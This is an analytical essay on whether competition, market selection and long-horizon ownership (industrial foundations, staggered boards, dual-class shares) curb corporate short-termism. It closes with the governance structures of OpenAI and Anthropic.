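Competition does not encourage every firm to innovate. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied 311 British-listed companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They weighted patents by how often later patents cited them, and measured competition by how thin an industry's profit margins were. Patenting was highest in industries with moderate competition and lower where competition was weaker or stronger, forming an inverted U. Their fitted curve peaks where profits, after the cost of capital, are about 5 percent of sales. Compared with that peak, it implies about 36 percent less patenting at a margin of 10 percent and about 31 percent less at a margin of 1 percent.

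They explain that a firm's incentive to innovate is the difference between what it would earn afterwards and what it earns now. Suppose two equally advanced firms each earn $10 million when competition is mild, and a firm that pulls ahead earns $15 million. When competition is fierce, equal firms earn $2 million each and a leader earns $14 million. Fiercer competition therefore raises the reward for pulling ahead from $5 million to $12 million. A firm that is already behind earns almost nothing in either case and can only hope to catch up. Fiercer competition lowers its reward for catching up from about $10 million to $2 million.

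Fierce competition thus encourages firms that are level with their rivals and discourages those that have fallen behind. In the model, it also leaves more industries divided between a leader and a laggard, so beyond some point the discouragement outweighs the encouragement.

Innovation can reduce competition, because a successful inventor may end up with the market to itself. To allow for this, Aghion and colleagues used changes in competition caused by government policy, including privatizations, the European single market and action against monopolies. They found a curve of the same shape. But a laggard that stops trying to catch up may be making a sound decision, so the falling side of the curve is not evidence of short-sightedness.

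Later evidence on innovation is disputed. Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen reported in 2016 that Chinese competition had increased patenting in Europe. Campbell and Mau (2019) reexamined the sample in *Trade Induced Technological Change* and found that average patents per firm had fallen by 94 percent, both at the firms most exposed to China and at firms that were not exposed.

### How long the investments last

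The best evidence on how competition affects the durability of firms' investments comes from China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. Until then, Congress had to renew China's low tariff rates every year, so American manufacturers could hope for protection. WTO membership ended that hope, and firms in industries with higher tariffs had more to lose. *Foreign Competition and the Durability of US Firm Investments* (Fromenteau, Schymik and Tscheke, 2019) uses data on 4,428 listed manufacturers to compare seven kinds of spending within the same firm and year, from advertising, which loses its value fastest, to land, which does not wear out.

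As competition increased, firms shifted toward assets with shorter lives. Chinese import competition rose by 57 percent between 1999 and 2003. The researchers estimate that this raised spending on advertising relative to spending on land by about 17 percent. If spending on land did not change, the average life of an investment fell by 66 days. The shift was strongest at the least productive firms and small or absent at the most productive fifth.

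These results are compatible with the finding that competition increases investment. Because Fromenteau and colleagues compare types of spending within a firm, they can't tell whether its total spending rose or fell. Industry leaders could have invested more while weaker firms put off new buildings.

In Fromenteau and colleagues' model, the firm maximizes its discounted profits and buys shorter-lived assets because it expects to earn less in future, although they describe this shift as short-termism. They also rank research as fairly short-lived, since its value falls by about 20 percent a year. A firm that maintained its research spending and postponed a factory would therefore seem to have shortened its horizon, even though myopic managers are quickest to cut research. When they ranked research as the longest-lived investment instead, the effect became smaller and less certain but did not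 disappear.

Evidence that investors' impatience plays a part comes from a draft paper, *Does product market competition affect a firm's investment horizon?*, which examined 60 large cuts in US tariffs between 1992 and 2005, each in a different industry. It estimated the life of a firm's plant and equipment by dividing what the firm had paid for them by a year's depreciation. The average was almost 11 years. After a tariff cut, asset lives fell by 0.2 to 0.3 years relative to firms in other industries, or about two to four months. (The draft misreads one of these estimates, 0.325 years, as a fall of 32.5 percent. It is about 3 percent.)

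Asset lives fell by about 0.8 years at firms whose shareholders traded often, but did not change significantly at firms with long-term shareholders. Lower expected profits alone should have affected both groups alike, so this difference is the best sign in these studies that competition makes pressure from the stock market worse. But short-term investors may prefer firms with less secure futures, and those firms would have cut back anyway. The effect was also clearer at firms that paid no dividends, which suggests that some lacked the money for long projects.

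### Research cuts and the quiet life

Asset lives don't measure spending that is never recorded as an asset. *Competition's impact on research and development real activities earnings management* (Barber and Hollie, 2020) examined one such type of spending, research, and measured competitive threat by how much rivals were changing their products relative to the firm's own. Firms under greater threat were more likely to use unusually low research spending to meet an earnings target. But Barber and Hollie also report a negative link between product threats and unusually low research spending, which they interpret as fear of falling behind. Both findings could be true if competition makes firms reluctant to cut research in most years but more tempted to do so when an earnings target is within reach. The study does not establish that competition caused either pattern.

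Competition seems to prevent ordinary waste. Between 1985 and 1991, American states passed 30 laws that made hostile takeovers harder and managers' jobs safer. Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does corporate governance matter in competitive industries?*, compared how firms performed after these laws. Operating performance fell significantly only in industries with little competition. Wages, overheads and the cost of supplies rose in those industries, which Giroud and Mueller take as a sign that managers preferred a quiet life. Share prices fell significantly on the first news of the laws, again only in those industries.

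A manager who wants a quiet life has a different fault from one who chases earnings. Cutting training raises operating performance at first, so a short-sighted manager could look like a good one by this measure. In Stein's model, the threat of a takeover makes managers short-sighted, so the antitakeover laws might have lengthened their horizons even while allowing more waste.

### What customers can see

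How a manager responds to competition depends partly on her firm's position. She has good reason to invest if the firm is level with its rivals and has money to spend, but more reason to look for quick returns if it is behind, short of cash or owned by impatient investors. Her response probably depends even more on what customers can see.

Suppose two broadband companies each charge $50 a month and spend $48 per customer, and one of them cuts $2 from its help line and $1 from its price. The lost help is worth $4 a month to the average customer. Customers who know this will avoid that company, so competition will discourage the cut. Customers who can't tell the difference will switch to it to save a dollar, and the other company will have to copy the cut to keep them. If competition then lowers the price to $48, both companies earn $2 per customer, as before, while customers have saved $2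 and lost $4 worth of help. A monopoly could have made the same cut and kept the savings, but no rival would have forced it to.

Few studies have tested this reasoning directly, and *Operational Distortion* notes that little academic research examines short-termism and competition together. Studies of patents and factories are a poor substitute, because outsiders can observe patents and factories far more easily than a help line.

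If customers in the broadband example never notice the cut, the cut is not short-termism, because even a patient owner would profit from it. If they notice after two years, the company with the better help line will win them back, provided it can afford to lose business until then. Fierce competition makes that harder because it leaves the company less profit to cover the lost business.

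## Do markets weed out short-sighted firms?

The broadband company with the better help line may win back its customers after two years, if it survives that long. Many economists have expected delayed rewards like this to eliminate bad management of every kind. They call this process market selection: some firms grow and others shrink or fail, whatever their managers intend. If it works well, short-termism should be rare among established firms, even without reforms to managers' pay or reporting rules.

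### Survival by profit

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists can predict what kinds of firms will prosper without assuming that managers calculate well, because firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, even if the profits came from luck. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which had gas stations. Soon only the travelers on that road would still be moving, though none of them had known where the gas was.

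Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that firms whose behavior happens to maximize expected returns will gain resources and expand, while other firms lose theirs. He concluded that economists can treat firms as if they maximized returns, however managers actually make decisions. If he was right, few surviving firms would give up long-run value to hit a target.

Alchian made the weaker claim that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors to survive. If every firm in an industry neglects training, none of them will fail for neglecting it. A firm's long survival also doesn't prove that it planned well. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, luck alone would leave about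 a hundred pairs still playing.

Alchian also doubted that firms find the best policy by trial and error. He compared a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can climb to the top of one rock, but it may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. Similarly, a firm that keeps only the changes that raise its profit would drop a project that loses money for two years before becoming profitable.

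### Routines, prices and time

In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), Sidney Winter asked what would have to be true for selection to produce the firms Friedman described. He and Richard Nelson developed this approach in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). The firms in their theory follow routines rather than calculating the best action. They sometimes revise these routines after searching for something better, and the most profitable firms tend to drive out the rest.

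In one version of a model described in *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), firms that maximize profit take over. This version holds prices fixed, gives every firm the same technology and has firms grow by reinvesting their earnings. One kind of firm is then the most profitable no matter which others are present, so it grows fastest until it dominates.

If prices can change, the most profitable policy may depend on what other firms do. Training is a plausible example. When most firms train their staff, a firm can save money by hiring skilled workers away from its rivals instead. When few firms train, there are few skilled workers to hire away, and training becomes profitable again, so neither policy stays the most profitable. Blume and Easley proved in 2002 that when prices respond to which firms are growing, the selection process may never settle down, and inefficient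 firms can drive out efficient ones.

Selection can also be slow. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), a review of this research, describes simulations by Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison in which competition took a very long time to reach a steady state. Weaker strategies often survived if they were well enough established early. The review also cites work by Daniel Levinthal and Hart Posen on how selection can itself be myopic. A firm that is still learning something valuable may fail before it benefits from what it learns.

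### A careless firm and a careful one

A simple example shows how slow selection can be. A careless firm skips maintenance and grows 10 percent a year, but each year it has a 5 percent chance of a breakdown that costs it half its size. A careful firm of the same initial size maintains its equipment and grows a safe 7 percent. Because growth compounds, we can find each firm's typical long-run growth rate by averaging logarithms:

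careless: ln(1.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.5) = 0.061

careful: ln(1.07) = 0.068

The careful firm grows faster in the long run, at about 6.8 percent a year compared with 6.1 percent for the careless firm. But at those rates, a typical careful firm would take about 99 years to become twice as large as a typical careless one, and in the meantime many careless firms will grow faster than the typical one through luck.

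| Years | Chance that the careless firm has had no breakdown | Its size relative to the careful firm if it has had none | Chance that it is the larger firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 1.15 | 77% |
| 20 | 36% | 1.7 | 36% |
| 50 | 8% | 4.0 | 28% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 15.9 | 26% |

After twenty years, more than a third of careless firms have had no breakdown and are about 1.7 times as large as their careful rivals. Even after a century, about a quarter of them are ahead.

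An investor who compares five-year records will usually prefer the careless firm, and so will a manager looking for a policy to copy. Alchian expected firms, unable to work out the best policy themselves, to imitate whatever successful firms seemed to have in common. Suppose half the firms in an industry start out careless. Every five years, each firm compares its recent growth with that of another firm chosen at random, and copies the other firm if the other firm grew faster. The careless share rises to 64 percent after the first round and 93 percent after the fourth, although careful firms typically grow faster in the long run.

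However, average growth differs from typical growth. Counting the chance of a breakdown, a careless firm's expected growth is 1.10 × 0.975 − 1, or 7.25 percent a year, slightly more than the careful firm's. If breakdowns strike firms independently, a few very lucky firms will keep the careless group's total size growing faster than the careful group's. A shareholder who owned a little of every firm would then be right to prefer carelessness, so the careless firms would not be short-termist. If a single storm could damage all the careless firms at once, owning many of them would not protect the shareholder, and the careless group would almost certainly fall behind eventually.

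If the yearly chance of a breakdown is slightly higher, at 6 percent, expected growth falls to 6.7 percent and carelessness becomes a bad investment even for that shareholder. Yet 73 percent of careless firms still come out ahead over five years, and after four rounds of imitation careless firms make up 89 percent of all firms.

Even people who study only the very best performers can mistake luck for skill. The 2017 review describes a model by Jerker Denrell, Chengwei Liu and Gaël Le Mens in which performance depends on skill and luck, good luck tends to last, and extreme luck is fairly common. Over time, outstanding results increasingly come from luck, and selection can work against the most skilled firms.

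### Why a firm that maximizes value may fail

*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) presents a model in which a firm that maximizes the present value of its payouts to investors is certain to go bankrupt eventually, while some firms that don't maximize it may last forever.

The firm's earnings are uncertain, and it fails if its capital runs out. Its owner decides when to pay money out and when to keep it as protection against losses. The first dollars she keeps make bankruptcy much less likely. Each further dollar adds less protection but still delays a payout. If she wants to maximize value, she therefore chooses a level of capital, *b*\*, and pays out everything above it. Since the firm never holds more than *b*\*, it will eventually have a run of losses long enough to bankrupt it.

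If a firm earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and its owner discounts at 8 percent, the best *b*\* in the simplest version of the model is about $6.5 million. A firm that starts with that much capital is worth $12.5 million and lasts 44 years on average.

Now suppose another owner has the same business and the same starting capital but pays out a fixed amount *w* each year for as long as the firm survives. The chance that it never fails is

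1 − exp[−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*]

where *m* is average yearly earnings, *y* is starting capital and *s* is the variance of yearly earnings. If she pays out $800,000 a year, the firm has a 48 percent chance of surviving forever, but its payouts are worth only about $8.1 million. She makes it safer by letting money pile up that investors would rather have.

Dutta and Radner argue that a firm that doesn't maximize value can still attract investors. The most productive businesses are usually scarce, so some money has to go to less productive ones, and these determine the return investors can demand. An owner with an unusually good business can meet that return without maximizing value. As new firms keep arriving, those that maximize value keep failing, while some of the others survive and accumulate, so after a long time almost none of the surviving firms are maximizers.

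The result depends on the assumptions that every available action carries some risk, extra capital brings diminishing returns, and raising new money after heavy losses is costly. If competitors could copy the best business instantly and without limit, investors would fund only firms that maximized value. Dutta and Radner note that the threat of a takeover could stop owners from hoarding so much, if takeovers were cheap enough.

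This is a good argument against Friedman, but not a defense of short-sighted firms. The survivors in the model are too cautious with their money, not too impatient. In the model, impatience shortens a firm's life considerably. An owner who discounted at 17 percent instead of 8 would keep only about $4 million in the business, and her firm would last about nine years on average.

Counting surviving firms can also give a misleading picture of how wealth is distributed among them. Dutta and Radner cite a model in which most firms aim to survive, but the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth. A firm that fails may still have served its investors well if it paid them generously beforehand.

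### Do patient investors end up with the money?

Even if badly run firms can survive, investors who misjudge them might lose their money to investors who don't. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) find that when markets are complete, meaning people can trade claims on every possible future event, patience and the accuracy of people's beliefs determine who keeps their wealth in the long run. Attitudes to risk make no difference, provided the economy's total resources stay within bounds.

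Suppose two investors have accurate beliefs and get the same benefit from a 1 percent increase in spending however rich they are. One discounts the future at 8 percent a year and the other at 17 percent. The impatient investor saves less, so her spending relative to the patient investor's falls by about 80 percent in twenty years. An investor can also fall behind because her beliefs are wrong. If she bets once a year on a fair coin and thinks heads has a 60 percent chance, she does so about as fast as she would with accurate beliefs and a discount rate two percentage points higher.

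If markets were complete and all investors had accurate beliefs, they would never fund a firm that wasted value, so such firms would be weeded out immediately. But real markets are incomplete, and Blume and Easley show that investors with accurate beliefs can lose out in incomplete markets. If other investors are too optimistic about an asset, they may drive its price so high that investors with accurate beliefs reasonably choose to spend more and save less, which shrinks their share of the wealth.

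Selection among investors would not solve Stein's problem either, because investors in his model already have accurate beliefs. Investors cannot trade claims on the benefits of one firm's staff training, so an investor who suspects that the training is worthwhile cannot bet on it directly.

Investors who do spot a mispriced long-term project may still leave it alone. *Equilibrium Short Horizons of Investors and Firms* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1990) starts from the premise that arbitrage, or trading to profit from a wrong price, costs more when the position may take years to pay off. Suppose a share worth $100 sells for $90, and holding it costs an arbitrageur a net 3 percent of the purchase price a year. If the price corrects after one year, she gains 11 percent and pays 3 percent, for a profit of 8 percent. If it takes five years, she pays 15 percent and loses money. To make the same 8 percent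 after five years, she would have to buy at about $81.

Arbitrageurs therefore concentrate on pricing errors that will soon be corrected, and assets that can stay mispriced for a long time end up further from their true value. This gives a manager who dislikes seeing her firm undervalued a reason to choose projects that investors can judge soon. All of this can happen even when everyone is well informed and rational. The argument assumes that arbitrageurs have limited money and that waiting is expensive for them, so it applies less to an investor with patient capital of her own.

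Lenders can add to the pressure. Milbradt's *Maturity Rationing and Collective Short-Termism* presents a model in which long projects are harder to finance, so some firms with good long projects switch to worse short ones. This makes borrowing more expensive for firms that already had short projects, and some of them switch to even shorter ones. As a result, firms collectively invest for too short a time, even though each is doing the best it can.

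### What surviving producers have in common

The data support Alchian's claim that profit decides which firms survive, but profit can have more than one source. Economists often measure a firm's productivity by its revenue for a given amount of labor, materials and equipment, because they rarely have data on prices. Suppose two box factories use the same inputs. One makes 100 boxes and sells them for $1 each, and the other makes 90 and sells them for $1.20 each. The second has higher revenue, $108 against $100, so it looks more productive even though it makes fewer boxes.

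In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (2008), Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson examined industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. Producers that made more from the same inputs tended to charge less, so measuring productivity by revenue hid some of their advantage. Both efficiency and strong demand helped producers survive, and earlier studies had understated both effects. An inefficient factory can therefore outlast a more efficient one if customers will pay more for its product.

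Customers may pay more for quality that took years to build, in which case selection favors patient firms. They may also pay more because they have no alternative, or because they have not yet noticed that the product is getting worse. Foster and colleagues did not measure managers' time horizons, so their results are consistent with either explanation.

There is little direct evidence that short-sighted firms fail sooner. Bhojraj and colleagues followed firms for three years and Kraft and colleagues for up to five, which is too short to show whether firms that gave up long-run value were more likely to disappear. Research on the survival of foundation-owned companies is closer to a direct test, but ownership is only an indirect measure of how far ahead managers look.

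A longer study would still face two problems. Firms in trouble often cut research because they are running out of money, so short horizons can be a symptom of approaching failure rather than its cause. Firms also disappear when others buy them, which may be a sign of success. Researchers would need an outside source of pressure on managers, such as the dates when their stock vests, and would then have to follow the firms for decades.

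### When someone else bears the loss

In the example of the careless firm, the breakdown hurts the firm that skipped the maintenance. If the whole loss fell on its neighbors or customers instead, the firm would grow 10 percent every year. After twenty years it would be certain to be about 1.7 times as large as its careful rival, and it would have caused one breakdown on average. A longer record helps investors see damage that luck has hidden, but not damage that falls on someone else, so even a century of results would only make them more convinced that the careless firm was the better one.

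Making the firm bear part of the loss may not be enough either. On these numbers, it would have to bear about 85 percent of the cost of each breakdown before a careful firm typically grew faster. (Selection arguments about AI raise the same issue of harm to outsiders.)

Wells Fargo's sales goals show how long a harmful practice can last when customers don't notice the harm. Employees gamed the goals for about fourteen years. The gaming ended because of outside pressure rather than the loss of customers to rival banks, and the bank survived the penalties.

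Sometimes the firm does fail, but too late to discipline the owner who made the decisions. The nursing home company ManorCare went bankrupt seven years after its owner, Carlyle, sold the company's real estate, so Carlyle lost much less than an owner whose money was still in the buildings would have. A penalty soon after care got worse would have come while Carlyle still had more to lose.

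## Can long-horizon owners shield a firm?

An owner that expects to keep a company forever cannot plan on an early exit like Carlyle's from ManorCare. The closest thing to such an owner is an industrial foundation, a self-owning nonprofit that holds a controlling stake in a company. These foundations are common in Northern Europe and little known elsewhere, though two leading AI developers now have something similar.

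### Owners that cannot easily sell

A foundation has no owners. A founder permanently gives it shares in a company, along with a charter that usually directs the foundation's board to keep control of the company and spend spare dividends on research or charity.

| Company | Foundation's share of capital | How control works |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk (medicines) | 28% | The foundation has 77% of the votes, mostly through unlisted shares with ten times the usual votes |
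| Carlsberg (beer) | about 30% | The foundation has about three-quarters of the votes, also through special shares |
| Bosch (car parts, appliances) | about 94% | The foundation has no votes; a separate trust body has almost all of them |
| Zeiss (optics) | 100% | The foundation is the only shareholder |

The charters make selling difficult. Novo Nordisk's foundation may not sell its special shares, and Zeiss's may not sell the company. A Danish foundation needs a public authority's permission to change such a rule, which it can sometimes get. The Carlsberg Foundation had to own more than half of the brewer's capital until 2007, when it won approval to own as little as a quarter, provided it kept a majority of the votes. The brewer could then issue shares to pay for a large acquisition.

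A controlling foundation removes the threat of a takeover, one of the two sources of short-termism in Stein's model. Novo Nordisk's executives own some of its ordinary shares, which trade every day, so they may still want a high price when they plan to sell.

A foundation has no shareholders who can dismiss its board. Many foundation boards choose their own successors, though the Royal Danish Academy, a learned society, picks the Carlsberg Foundation's board. The Danish Business Authority checks that foundations obey the law and their charters, but it does not judge whether they run their companies well. Economists would therefore expect foundation-owned companies to become inefficient.

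### How foundation-owned companies perform

*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared Danish companies under different kinds of owner. Foundations kept their stakes much longer than other owners. Their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less, survived longer, and scored higher on an index of long-term behavior in areas such as finance and investment.

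Most of these findings also have a less favorable explanation. A company may keep its manager because its owner is patient or because nobody is paying attention. Dutta and Radner's model also predicts low borrowing and long survival for owners too cautious to maximize value. Profitability is therefore the more useful test. Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose reported in 2004 that foundation-owned companies on the Danish stock market did at least as well as other listed companies. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a later review, describes the model as financially sustainable and reports that these companies pay well and fire people less often. It also notes that the model needs good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted". Evidence on research spending is harder to interpret, because Novo Nordisk accounts for so much of Danish corporate research that it can dominate any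 average.

Foundations may also have started with unusually good firms. Founders rarely set up a foundation to preserve a failing business, and a company has usually outlived its dangerous early years by the time its founder gives it away. If established firms had a 2 percent chance of failing each year and young ones 6 percent, 67 percent of the established firms would still exist after twenty years, compared with 29 percent of the young ones, even if the foundations did nothing. Researchers can compare firms of the same age and size, but founders do not choose at random which companies to give to foundations, and researchers cannot observe what those founders knew about their companies' prospects.

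The funding of this research is another reason for some caution. In *Corrigendum*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped pay for the 2018 study. The original article had not mentioned this. The results may still be right, but independent researchers have done little to check them.

Henry Hansmann and Thomsen compared foundations using data on more than 100 Danish companies. Companies did better when the foundation kept some distance from them, for example by having few people serve on both boards. A foundation board that also manages the company has nobody above it to notice mistakes, whereas a separate board can act more like an outside owner.

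### Novo Nordisk's boardroom in 2025

Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, lost more than half its market value between mid-2024 and May 2025 as the American company Eli Lilly gained ground. In May the company announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave, partly because of the falling share price. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had once run the company, began attending board meetings as an observer. In September a new chief executive announced 9,000 job cuts, about 11 percent of the workforce.

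The foundation then turned to the board. The directors proposed adding some new members and keeping some current ones for continuity, but the foundation wanted a more thorough change. When the two sides could not agree, the chair, the vice chair and five other directors said they would step down. At a special meeting on November 14, the foundation used its votes to install its own candidates, including Sørensen, who became chair and kept his job at the foundation.

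The other shareholders, who own 72 percent of the capital, could not have stopped this. At a conventional company with scattered shareholders, an activist investor might have needed to campaign for months to replace so many directors. The foundation's permanent stake therefore neither made it passive nor protected Novo Nordisk's managers when the share price fell. This does not prove short-termism, because Sørensen complained that the board had been too slow to recognize changes in the American market, and a patient owner could reasonably object to that. But with the same man chairing both boards, the foundation has given up much of the distance that Hansmann and Thomsen found helpful, and he will be harder to replace if he is wrong.

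### Staying off the stock market

A firm can also avoid impatient shareholders by staying private. In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist compared listed US firms with private ones of similar size in the same industry. The listed firms invested roughly half as much relative to their assets and responded less when their investment opportunities improved. The difference in responsiveness was largest in industries where share prices react most strongly to earnings news, as Stein's model would predict.

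A large private firm and a small listed one may be similar in size but differ in most other ways. The private firms' accounts also came from a database that did not report research separately, so the comparison mostly concerns buildings and equipment. Naomi Feldman, Laura Kawano and colleagues later used US tax returns, which cover private firms far more completely, and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that listed firms invested more than comparable private ones, especially in research, and that firms shifted investment toward research after going public.

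Erik Gilje and Jérôme Taillard studied natural gas producers, whose investment opportunities outsiders can see. When gas prices rose or new shale deposits became accessible, listed producers increased their drilling more than private ones did. Drilling is expensive, and listed firms can raise money more easily. Staying private removes the pressure of a daily share price but makes capital harder to get. Which effect matters more probably depends on how much money the firm needs.

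Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) comes closest to a natural experiment. It compares firms that went public with firms that filed to but then withdrew, and uses stock market swings just after filing to separate the effect of listing from differences in firm quality. After firms listed, their own patents became less influential and some of their best inventors left, but they also hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside.

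### Staggered boards and extra votes

Listed companies can also protect their managers with a staggered board, where shareholders elect only about a third of the directors each year. A hostile buyer then needs two annual meetings to win a majority. In the earlier example from Stein's model, cutting the chance of a takeover from 5 percent to 1 percent would lower the manager's hurdle rate from 45 percent to 17 percent.

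Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, argues in *The Myth that Insulating Boards Serves Long-Term Value* (2013) that protecting boards from shareholders does more harm than good. He accepts that markets can be short-sighted. But a board that shareholders cannot remove can waste money for a long time, so advocates of protection have to show that it prevents more damage than it allows. He cites earlier research linking staggered boards to lower firm value, and his own work with Alon Brav and Wei Jiang, which found no decline in companies' performance during the five years after activist investors intervened.

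Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe (2017) followed US firms from 1978 to 2015 in *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited*. They examined how a firm's value changed when it adopted or dropped a staggered board, rather than comparing firms with and without one. They found no evidence that staggered boards lowered value. At firms that did a lot of research, or that depended on close relationships with employees, customers or suppliers, staggered boards were associated with higher value.

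These results conflict partly because the methods are prone to different biases. If firms with low share prices adopt staggered boards because they fear a takeover, a comparison between firms will make staggered boards look harmful even if they have no effect. Following the same firm over time avoids that problem but creates another, because firms choose when to change. Directors who expect good news may stagger the board before the share price rises, and directors in trouble may give up a staggered board to placate shareholders.

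Two court rulings provide a cleaner test. In October 2010 a Delaware court weakened staggered boards by letting Airgas shareholders bring forward an annual meeting, and the state's supreme court reversed the decision in November. Alma Cohen and Charles Wang found that shares of firms with staggered boards rose after the first ruling and fell after the second, which supports Bebchuk's view that these boards lower firm value. Yakov Amihud and Stoyan Stoyanov later found that the effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded a few very small firms. The average effect on value is probably small. Bebchuk may still be right about badly run firms, and Cremers and colleagues about firms with long research projects, because opposite effects could cancel out in an average.

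Founders can get stronger protection from dual-class shares, which give them more voting power than their share of the equity would. Larry Page and Sergey Brin defended the arrangement when Google went public in 2004, arguing that outside pressure tempts companies to sacrifice long-term opportunities to meet quarterly expectations. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 41 percent of US companies going public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. In Ritter's data, dual-class technology companies since 1980 have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while single-class ones have trailed by 2.4 points.

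This comparison has the same weakness as the foundation studies, because founders can most easily insist on extra votes when investors are eager to own their companies. Three years is also a short time over which to test long-term protection. Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that dual-class firms start with higher valuations than similar single-class firms but lose the advantage as they age. A founder keeps her extra votes even though her judgment may become less valuable over time.

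### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its founders said that freedom from financial obligations would let them focus on benefiting people. It later created a business that the nonprofit controlled to raise money. In October 2025, the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

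The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and it keeps this power even if new share sales reduce its 26 percent stake. Its safety and security committee can order the company to halt the release of a model. Under conditions agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions.

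This arrangement is stronger on paper than Novo Nordisk's, but at the time of the restructuring nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. To overrule that board, they would have had to overrule themselves. By Hansmann and Thomsen's measure, the foundation had very little distance from the company.

The nonprofit's board used its most drastic power in November 2023, under the earlier structure, when it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, many of whom stood to get rich from a pending share sale, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but the company could not operate without its staff. No comparable public fight has tested the foundation's current right to remove directors, or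 its committee's right to stop a release over the company's objections.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust resembles a foundation owner but has no financial stake in the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) helped draft the trust's original design and describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Under it, five trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority, and they get advance notice of certain major decisions. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents this as a way to balance shareholders' interests with the public's when a decision could have consequences far beyond the company.

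The trust's stock has no economic value and, according to Anthropic (2026), the trustees hold no equity in the company, so they don't gain when the share price rises. A foundation, by contrast, needs dividends to fund its grants. This makes the trustees more independent, but not completely independent. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that one trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become an Anthropic executive. Trustees who hope for such jobs have a reason not to annoy the company.

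Before it went public, Anthropic gave a company owned by its seven co-founders a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported in August that the aim was to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

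Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven founders together own about 10 percent of Anthropic. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the company. They would then personally lose about two cents of every dollar that a bad decision cost the company, while keeping their majority of the votes. Bebchuk's worry about entrenched managers applies here, although founders who care about the charities receiving their shares would feel more of the loss. The special share has no fixed end date, but it lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board would then have staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

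The trust has used its power to appoint directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists three of its appointees who were on the board in early October: the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former White House official Chris Liddell and the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. After Narasimhan's appointment in April, the trust's appointees briefly held four of the seven seats, a majority. Jay Kreps, one of the four, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they disagreed with the founders about releasing a model, they would have to act through the directors they appointed, and no public case shows what would happen.

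It is also unclear how well the trust would survive a serious dispute. In the 2023 design, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe for investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the trust may be unable to do anything stockholders dislike if they can overrule it, and that outsiders could not judge because Anthropic had not published the details. The terms were still undisclosed on October 22, 2026, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article that Bilanz ran in German. Mowshowitz (2026) read the registration statement and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees also decided the outcome of the 2023 dispute at OpenAI, and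 many employees own shares in both companies.

### What a listing changes

Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had raised $75 billion in June. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reports that Anthropic's shares opened on November 19 at $111.50, 34 percent above the offer price, and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion.

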